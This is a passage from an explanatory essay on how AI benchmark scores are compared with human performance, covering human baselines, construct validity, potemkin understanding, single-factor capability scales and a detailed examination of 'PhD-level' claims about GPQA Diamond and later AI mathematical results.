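People had one advantage in the comparison, because the human score on most of the tasks is a majority vote among several workers, which usually beats a typical individual. Declerck and colleagues were writing about specialised systems from 2023 and earlier, so their findings undermine the "superhuman" label of that period but don't show how current models compare with people.

With Atari video games, a change of comparison group reversed the verdict. Researchers usually reported an AI player's score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a particular human baseline:

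(AI's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, pointed out that the human baseline for Atari games was closer to a beginner's score. Rainbow, a leading system of the late 2010s, had a median of about 200% of that baseline, which looks superhuman, but the human world records have a median of 4,400% on the same scale. When the researchers made the world records the new 100% and retested Rainbow under stricter conditions, its median fell to 2.83%, and it beat the record in only 3 of 58 games.

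Earlier tests had stopped play after 30 minutes, while people had set the records over several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues removed the limit, which made little difference, since the median with it was 2.61%. World records may be too strict for any claim short of "superhuman", because each is the best result by anyone who has seriously tried. A system could beat nearly all good players and still fall far short of the record. The study is from 2019 and doesn't cover later systems.

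Even a win against the best player may not show that an AI system is good at a game. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks whether a chess program is good at chess if it can beat a world champion but might lose to an amateur. People who can beat champions rarely lose to beginners, so a champion's record is a fair guide to how they will do against weaker players. An AI system's strengths may follow a different pattern, in which case a single win is less informative than the same win by a person.

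### What a sound baseline needs

Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that published human baselines often use small samples of whoever was available, give people and models different questions, and leave out the margin of error. Most of these faults can be avoided, but doing so costs money.

Small differences in a test can change people's scores substantially. Kang and colleagues, whose image tests showed the effect of viewing time, also found that people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when they chose among the original two to five options instead of just two. They therefore recommend giving people and models identical questions, options and scoring. They also recommend letting people see the question first, take their time, and zoom in where small details matter.

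Researchers should publish these conditions too. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues checked, only one stated a time limit for its participants. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%. When Kang and colleagues tried to reproduce this score, their participants got 61% at best, on a sample of the questions and at a fixed picture size.

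The human and model figures should also be the same kind of statistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to justify comparing a model's average with anything other than the human average, such as the best person's score. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. Participants also need a reason to try hard, because on a test of dangerous abilities, a half-hearted human effort would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

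The right comparison group depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least secondary school. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to tools. Evaluators would report what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding, along with the uncertainty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample on each one.

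This would give "human-level" a definite meaning, but it would not help much with "expert-level" or "superhuman". A representative sample of 1,000 adults would contain only a few doctors, and a claim about its 99th percentile would depend on about ten people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything that people can do. They include the schooling requirement because many real-world tasks need some formal education, but on tasks that reward schooling, a system at the median of this group would rank above the median of all adults.

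Romero and colleagues propose comparing models with the whole world's population. They rate a question's difficulty as L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who could answer it. If the base B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A model's level would then mean the same thing on any test. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they start from existing results, such as international school tests, and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version's errors were small. However, there are no worldwide results to check the world estimates against.

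## What a test can be said to measure

A score can be accurate, and the comparison with people fair, while the test measures something other than the ability in the headline. This is a question of construct validity, an idea psychologists developed for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly and a questionnaire can only indicate. "Reasoning" and "mathematical ability" are constructs in the same sense. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat validity as the degree to which a benchmark score supports a claim about the ability.

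### Four premises

With one try at each problem, OpenAI's o1 averaged 11.1 out of 15 on the 2024 AIME. Someone who concludes that o1 is good at mathematics, and can therefore help an engineer with calculations, relies on four premises:

1. The answers were right.
2. The questions represent the field, in this case mathematics.
3. Success on them indicates an ability, as opposed to memory or a knack for one style of question.
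4. The ability carries over to other tasks, such as the engineer's calculations.

A wrong answer key undermines the first premise, and contamination undermines the third. Whether the questions represent the field depends on who wrote them and why. For example, students take the AIME without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that results on such problems would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

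An average can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge of a field. In the chemistry example, all 40 missed questions could have been on synthesis. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly models from five families performed across the subfields of 19 benchmarks. Performance was much more uneven on some benchmarks than on others, and averages from the more uneven ones were more likely to overstate broad competence.

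GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shows how hard it can be to name the ability a test measures. Its creators presented it as a test of informal reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics but are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning.

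The last premise is the one the public cares about. People want to know whether a model can file their taxes, price their insurance or teach their children mathematics, as Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, but none of those jobs consists of solving competition problems.

### How well benchmark makers support the premises

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Most (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily available data supplied all the questions in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of them in another 27.0%. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence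 that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. When two specialists reviewed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, and the review leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

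When AI developers report results, they often label a benchmark differently from how its creators do. In 2025, 11 leading developers released 139 models and highlighted 231 benchmarks in their announcements. The creators of LiveCodeBench describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI listed it under coding for one model and "cost-efficient intelligence" for another. Writing code takes reasoning, so the labels are not absurd, but a reader who sees one company's "reasoning" score and another's "coding" score may not realise that both come from the same test.

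The papers introducing the most popular general-knowledge benchmarks distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. MMLU-Pro, for example, is supposed to demand more reasoning than MMLU. It adds six wrong options to each question and includes more college-level problems.

Researchers can check whether such distinctions show up in models' scores. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Two thermometers, for example, should agree with each other more closely than either does with a barometer.

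Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ran 53 models on the benchmarks, which they grouped by the concept each was meant to measure. After dropping eight that were saturated or too sensitive to formatting, they compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Tests of the same capability converged, ranking the models similarly. But reasoning tests agreed about as closely with knowledge tests as with one another. Of the four capabilities, only summarisation was distinct from the others. A single ability score per model also predicted its answers to individual questions on a reasoning test and a knowledge test about as well as two separate scores did.

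Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because scores on tests with the same label were often only weakly correlated. BBQ, a bias test, asks questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like a reasoning test does than like other bias tests do. That score is often the only bias result that developers publish.

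Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. Tests on which an AI judge grades free-form answers tended to resemble one another, whatever they were meant to measure.

Current scores may fail to separate reasoning from knowledge because larger models tend to do better at everything, and the open models that Desai and colleagues tested ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't remove the general effect of model size. Their result is therefore good evidence that current scores can't support separate claims about "reasoning" and "knowledge", but weaker evidence that the two are the same thing inside a model.

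### Why exams work better for people

An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions on its subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is enough to test people, because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have.

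To put this formally, let an interpretation f of a concept be a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and let f\* be the correct one. The interpretations that people might hold form a set F_h. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a minimal set for which

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*.

Any person who answers every question in S correctly has understood the concept. Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, F_l. If F_l includes some that no person would hold, a model can answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

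A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But the score doesn't guarantee that the model has the ability the exam is meant to test, or that it can use that ability elsewhere.

It's easier to assume that a person's exam results carry over to their work for another reason too. Almost anyone who can pass a law exam can also follow a conversation, remember yesterday's instructions and notice a missing page. A lawyer's work depends on these abilities, but examiners don't need to test them. For a model, each ability needs separate evidence.

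### Correct definitions, wrong applications

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by judging whether examples fitted, producing new examples under constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit. GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

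The models got about 40% of both the production and editing tasks wrong, and they misjudged about 28% of the examples. The published error rate for judging examples is 0.55, but that is on a scale where 1 equals the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two options.

Those are high rates for anyone who has just defined the concept, but the study did not measure a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at sample failures and concluded that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors. That is plausible for rhymes, but less obvious for inventing a game in which only certain players have a strictly dominant strategy, or for spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, where the researchers relied on hired experts for the right answers. People also make slips with concepts they understand, which the formal argument does not allow for.

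In a second experiment, models produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did far better, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. But DeepSeek-R1 still applied concepts poorly, getting 52% of the editing tasks wrong, which tied for the worst result.

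Nobody appears to have repeated the original 32-concept test on the models of 2026. The closest thing to a retest uses ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a model works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) gave 400 puzzles from the first edition to five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, the models had to use its rule in five other tasks: write a program for it, judge five examples, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid.

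The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tasks on more than 8%.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks, since a model with an independent 85% chance on each would pass all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore ran a more careful comparison on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Giving it the five different tasks once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it got the same kind of task five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to be ordinary unreliability, with a smaller share that appears only when the task changes. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings, stronger ones have since replaced them, and there is again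 no proper human baseline for the five tasks.

The distinction between applying a concept unreliably and having a concept that no person would recognise may not matter much to an employer, because a worker who understands a rule but misapplies it one time in five still needs supervision. It does matter for the theory, because unreliability may shrink as models improve or spend longer on each task, whereas an unrecognisable concept might persist through both changes while the model still passes the exam.

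### The case for a single scale

The best reply to these doubts is that models' scores on very different benchmarks are correlated. If each test measured only quirks of its own design, a model's score on one would be of little use in predicting its score on another.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumed that

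score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores rise beyond that point. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, they would score about 28% and 93%.

One number per model fits the data well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities from these same scores, so this figure measures how well the formula fits them more than how well it predicts new results. The scale's ranking of models also broadly matches users' experience of them.

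Later work found the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 12 benchmarks on a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its scores also come from Artificial Analysis.

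This agreement is too strong to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. Kearns analysed a different leaderboard and concluded that the general factor there is largely a stand-in for model size. Zhu found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, and that release date alone explains about half of the variation in the general factor on the newer leaderboard. Many things have grown together, as with the children's shoes and vocabulary. The remaining correlation is substantial, though, and it is useful to know that AI has improved across the range of tests.

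A single scale also misses some real differences. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, where Gemini models beat their predictions. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension and named it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and predicted them from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one, by about 4% of the variance. Three factors did better with the prediction methods that worked best, but one factor did better with others.

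If one general factor accounts for most benchmark scores, a high score on a reasoning test is decent evidence that a model will also do well on other benchmarks, but poor evidence of anything specific to reasoning.

### When a ranking is enough

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes a related defence of benchmarks in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt accepts most of the criticisms, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Yet the field made real progress by competing on them. Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores don't.

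Image-recognition models ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a deliberately messy dataset that matched ImageNet only in size, and trained the leading designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order again. However, accuracy figures changed from one dataset to the next, even when the datasets were similar.

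Hardt has reservations about extending this to language models. In the image experiments, every model trained on the same data. Language models train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a worse model may rank higher because it has had more practice at that kind of task. The remedy, which leaderboards rarely use, is to give every model the same practice before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this with two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, on which the model rankings differed at first but became much more alike after each model had practised on the task.

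The other reservation is about leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding a few weak models can change the order of the strong ones at the top, just as a minor candidate can change who wins an election.

Some headline claims need only a ranking, such as "the best model yet", "better than its predecessor" or "open models have overtaken last year's leaders". A company choosing between two models may also need only a ranking. An imperfect test can be good enough for these purposes, provided that the gap between the models exceeds the sampling error and the models were prepared in similar ways. A buyer with a specialised need should still look at specialised tests, because two models with close general scores can easily rank in the opposite order on coding or vision.

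The claim "AI beats chemists" ranks people and models on one scale, but all the evidence for a common scale comes from comparing models with other models. A person and a model with the same exam score may differ widely on another task, so their order could change from test to test. According to the abstract of Hardt's 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, test scores are especially misleading in comparisons between humans and machines.

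Claims that a model is "expert-level" or "PhD-level" need still more support, because they assert that it has reached a certain standard. A ranking can't establish that, since all the ranked models may fall below the standard, or all above it. These claims need all four premises, including evidence from the work itself that the ability carries over. So do claims that a model can't do something, because a low score may reflect an unfamiliar test format, and a model may have an ability that no existing test detects.

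Claims that express progress as a fraction or a multiple also need a meaningful unit. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, but any other zero would fit the data equally well. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 1.66 times the original GPT-4's 1.60, but if the zero were one unit lower, it would be only 1.40 times as high. Moving the zero doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it makes sense to say that o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on these benchmarks. Some composite indexes are used to claim that AI is halfway to human ability, but that also requires deciding where human ability lies on the scale, which can't be determined from models' scores alone.

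## "PhD-level": the claim and the test behind it

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, the science test that includes the Diamond questions. Eleven months later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed journalists on GPT-5. He compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student, and said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. At the launch the next day, PBS reported, Altman compared GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything".

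| | o1, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" | "like a PhD-level expert" |
| Subjects | Three sciences | "Any topic" |
| What the claim compares | Share of questions answered correctly | How a conversation feels |
| People in the comparison | PhD-holders recruited by OpenAI | Nobody in particular |
| Qualification | Not "more capable than a PhD in all respects" | None in the quoted remarks |

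The qualification in the first column comes from OpenAI, which said in its announcement that o1 was better only at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve".

The second claim is far broader, but little of the evidence behind it compared GPT-5 with people who have doctorates. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI cited record scores in mathematics, coding and health, and reported that GPT-5 outperformed its other models on tasks from more than 40 occupations. Outperforming those models on legal or logistics tasks doesn't show how GPT-5 compares with someone who has a doctorate in law. GPQA, where the phrase "PhD-level" started, has no questions on law, history or economics.

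Other executives disagreed about the phrase. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that the chatbot Grok was "better than PhD level in everything". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called talk of PhD-level AI "nonsense", as Tangermann reported in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Both run competitors of OpenAI, so their opinions are weak evidence for or against the claim.

### What the test asks

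Specialists wrote GPQA's 448 four-option questions and tried to make them "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. GPQA Diamond, the version most developers report, contains 198 of the hardest questions. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out in 2023.

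One of the questions, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* prints in full, asks which of four energy differences would allow someone to clearly tell apart two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The energy of a state that lasts for a time τ is blurred by about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. For the shorter-lived state, the blur is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

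A physicist who remembers the relation can answer in a minute, while a biologist with a search engine first has to find out which relation applies. The problem is short and self-contained, and has a known answer. Solving it doesn't require reading a paper, choosing a research question or noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

The 34% also shows how narrow a doctorate is, since the non-experts were PhD candidates in other fields, according to the newsletter From the New World. Suppose a physicist gets 70% of Diamond's physics questions right and 34% of the rest. Physics makes up about 43% of the test, so the physicist would score about 50% overall, roughly what GPT-4o got. The real score would probably be lower, because Diamond leaves out questions that most non-experts answered correctly. The expert average of 70% therefore describes a panel of specialists, each presumably working in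 their own field. A model that matches it in all three sciences has a breadth that hardly any individual scientist has.

### o1's score by subject

With one try at each question, o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond. Its results varied widely by subject, as the appendix to OpenAI's announcement shows. The appendix doesn't list the number of questions in each subject, but its percentages fit a split of 86, 93 and 19.

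| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o (%) | o1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 64.7 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 69.2 |
| All | 198 | 50.6 | 77.3 |

On the 112 questions outside physics, o1 averaged about 65%. OpenAI's recruited experts averaged just under 70% on the whole test, so o1's lead over them came from physics. The table of results by subject lists only models, so it is impossible to tell whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. The experts may have found the chemistry questions harder too, and if they averaged 60% on those, o1 beat them there as well.

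The biology score is based on so few questions that one more right answer would raise it by five points. The 7.6-point rise over GPT-4o equals between one and two more right answers.

From the New World argues that GPQA measures information retrieval rather than reasoning. The question about quantum states partly supports this, since its main difficulty is recalling the right formula. But o1, which reasons before it answers, scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics and 24 points higher in chemistry. If the questions only required recall, extra reasoning should have helped much less. However, some of the gain may have come from differences in what the two models had learned.

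### Four scores for the same experts' level

Whether o1 exceeded "PhD-level accuracy" depends on which of the four expert scores in circulation it is compared with. The last column of the table shows how many of the 138 entries on Vals AI's Diamond leaderboard are above each expert score. Some of these entries are the same model under different settings.

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions | Entries above it |
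|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Experts with PhDs or working towards them | The wider GPQA set | 105 |
| 69.7% | PhD-holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | 96 |
| 74% | The experts who got 65%, leaving out clear mistakes | The wider GPQA set | 87 |
| 81.3% | The experts who checked the questions | Diamond | 65 |

Forty entries are "PhD-level" by the lowest of the four human-expert scores but not by the highest. o1's 77.3% beats three of the four. OpenAI compared o1 with experts it had recruited itself and called it the first model to surpass human experts on the test. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, used the 81.3% score and named a later model, o3, as the first, with 87.7%. The survey gives the expert score as 81.3% in its text and 81.2% in its chart. The 2026 edition still uses 81.2%, according to R&D World.

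The 81.3% is probably too high as an estimate of what experts can do, because the same experts' answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond. Some of the questions they did well on were kept because of lucky answers, so a new group of equally good experts would probably score lower.

*Sanity Checks* says that questions were selected for Diamond only if both experts answered them correctly. The experts would then have scored 100% on Diamond, but they scored 81.3%, so the rule must have been looser. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) says that both experts had to agree on the problem and its answer. That rule would allow the lower score, because an expert could have got a question wrong at first and agreed with the answer afterwards.

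OpenAI's recruits scored nearly 12 points lower on the same questions. The way the questions were selected could explain much of that gap, though the recruits may also have been less well matched to the questions or less motivated. Their 69.7% is the better comparison for a model because they had no part in choosing the questions. But OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how many experts it recruited, how it matched them to subjects, how long they had or whether they could search the web. Their score corresponds to 138 right answers out of 198 and o1's to 153, a 15-question lead that sampling error might account for.

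The 65% and 74% come from the wider collection, not Diamond. *Sanity Checks* identifies that collection as the 448 questions. The Memo's *Special edition*, a commentator's newsletter on o1, instead attributes the 74% to an extended version of the test.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) gives both figures when describing the 198 Diamond questions, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* does the same with the 65%. Comparing models with that 65% makes them look better than a comparison on the same questions would. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, scored 69.4% in Vals AI's run, well above 65% but just below OpenAI's recruits.

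The 74% figure has also changed meaning. *Prompting Science Report 1* keeps the original wording, which says the experts recognised clear mistakes of their own in retrospect. *Sanity Checks* instead says they found the questions flawed. Dropping flawed questions would be fair to both experts and models, because such questions would lower a model's score too. Forgiving experts' mistakes on sound questions raises only the experts' score, unless the model gets the same allowance.

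Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page from the UK government's collection of AI tests, wrongly attributes the 69.7% to the 2023 paper that introduced GPQA. The top of the same page says that PhD-level experts reach 65%. OpenAI seems to have made the same mistake about its own figure. Its *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, "below the expert baseline of 70%". The accompanying paper, *FrontierScience*, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, credits that baseline to GPQA's creators, but it matches the figure OpenAI collected a year after GPQA came out.

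A model's settings can also determine whether it scores above the human baseline. In December 2025, Inspect Evals measured GPT-5.1 at 65.2%, below the human baseline listed on its page. Vals AI measured the same model at 86.6%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model reasoned much less in the Inspect Evals run, which took about two minutes for the whole test.

### Other things "PhD-level" could mean

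Universities don't award doctorates for answering multiple-choice questions. A month after GPT-5's launch, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed a different standard in the blog post *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (Computational Complexity, 2025): "the ability to understand a (well-presented) research paper or talk in the field". Fortnow set aside factual knowledge because anyone can look things up. Many doctoral programmes test this ability in an oral exam, where candidates answer questions about a list of papers they have prepared.

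Fortnow then gave GPT-5 such an exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper shows that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it is not, so a candidate has to explain how both can be right. GPT-5's answers were a little more technical than Fortnow wanted, but would probably have passed.

This oral exam is closer to what a PhD student does than GPQA is, but it was informal and had only one examiner, in one field. A reader of Computational Complexity noted that the newer paper cites the older one, which makes the apparent contradiction easier to handle. Another said that oral exams work for people because people can't remember large amounts of material without understanding it, which is close to Mancoridis and colleagues' point about giving human exams to language models. A follow-up question that no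 paper answers would be a better test, and Fortnow did ask the more powerful GPT-5 Pro about new directions.

A stricter definition of "PhD-level" requires new research, which a doctoral thesis has to contain. In 2025 Fortnow thought language models mostly hadn't reached this level. No model had made real progress on the open questions Fortnow gave it, and few other people had reported success.

OpenAI tried to measure part of this gap with FrontierScience, a test that Wang and colleagues introduced in December 2025. For its research section, 45 scientists wrote 60 public tasks, each meant to resemble a piece of a real project and to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks each answer using the task's own ten-point scheme, and seven points count as a pass. GPT-5.2 passed 25% of these tasks. It scored 77% on the other section, which has short-answer questions in the style of international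 science olympiads, and 92% on GPQA.

The same model looks well above PhD level on one test and well below it on another. The 25% is hard to interpret, though. OpenAI's announcement gives no score for scientists on the same tasks, and a typical PhD might also fail many that lie outside a narrow speciality. The test's makers also discarded or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's own models had done well, which lowers those models' scores. But the tasks are easier than research in one important way, because someone has already chosen the problem and stated it clearly. OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out much of science, including forming new hypotheses and working with physical experiments.

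Even the term "PhD" is used loosely. Wang and colleagues' "PhD scientists" include doctoral candidates, as does the group of experts who scored 65% on GPQA. "PhD-level" therefore covers both a third-year doctoral student and a senior professor, although their abilities differ greatly.

### The claim in late 2026

On GPQA, the claim is now true whichever of the four expert scores is used. GPT-6 Astra has the top score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, 96.3%, about 27 points above the experts OpenAI recruited. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called the test "clearly saturated" in May. By September, Vals AI had 26 entries above 90% and had stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA from its overall index the same month, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

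The remaining few points may have little to do with science. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16 of the 198, may be invalid. The best model's score of 96.3% leaves only about seven wrong answers. Either the model got credit on at least nine faulty questions, whether by guessing what the writer meant, by luck or by having seen the answers, or fewer questions are faulty than Epoch estimated.

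Judged by new research, "PhD-level" now understates what AI can do in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Most doctoral theses don't settle a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades.

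In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open question in computer science, and had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their definitions look almost alike, but there is a fast method for calculating the determinant, and the new result proves that no fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent. Fortnow, who a year earlier had seen few signs of original research from language models, wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it was "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

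Aaronson describes another result, a faster algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. That problem had also been open for decades. The three researchers wrote that an AI model had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, whereas a doctoral student usually has to supply at least some of the ideas.

A count of how many problems on a fixed list have been resolved is better evidence than announced successes, which don't reveal how many attempts failed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, so no laboratory chose the list. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year. The count doesn't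 measure how likely a model is to solve the problem in a particular student's thesis. Some of the results also came from unreleased models, which subscribers can't use.

Mathematics may suit AI unusually well, because others can check a proof without repeating the work that led to it. A biologist with a promising hypothesis has to grow cells and wait for the results. Neither GPQA nor FrontierScience tests that kind of work, so a proof of VP ≠ VNP and a score of 96% don't show whether AI can do PhD-level laboratory science.

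Models fail at some tasks that don't require a doctorate. In May 2026 Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them and asked models at which step of the instructions each part first appeared. The best models got about 40% right. Epoch had no firm human baseline, but its informal trials suggested that people can do this in well under half an hour. GPT-5.5 Pro also regularly failed one grade-school word problem, although Epoch noted that it is something of a trick question, that people get it wrong too, and that it doubted such questions matter much in practice. Newer models may do better on both tasks. The furniture failure is a more serious problem for the claim, since engineers and experimental scientists often have to match a diagram to the objects in front of them.

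Altman's version of the claim covers any topic, so it is false if the model falls clearly short in even one field. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its research work. OpenAI's narrower 2024 statement covers only some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve, so falling short in one field would not make it false.

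## "Expert-level" at a profession

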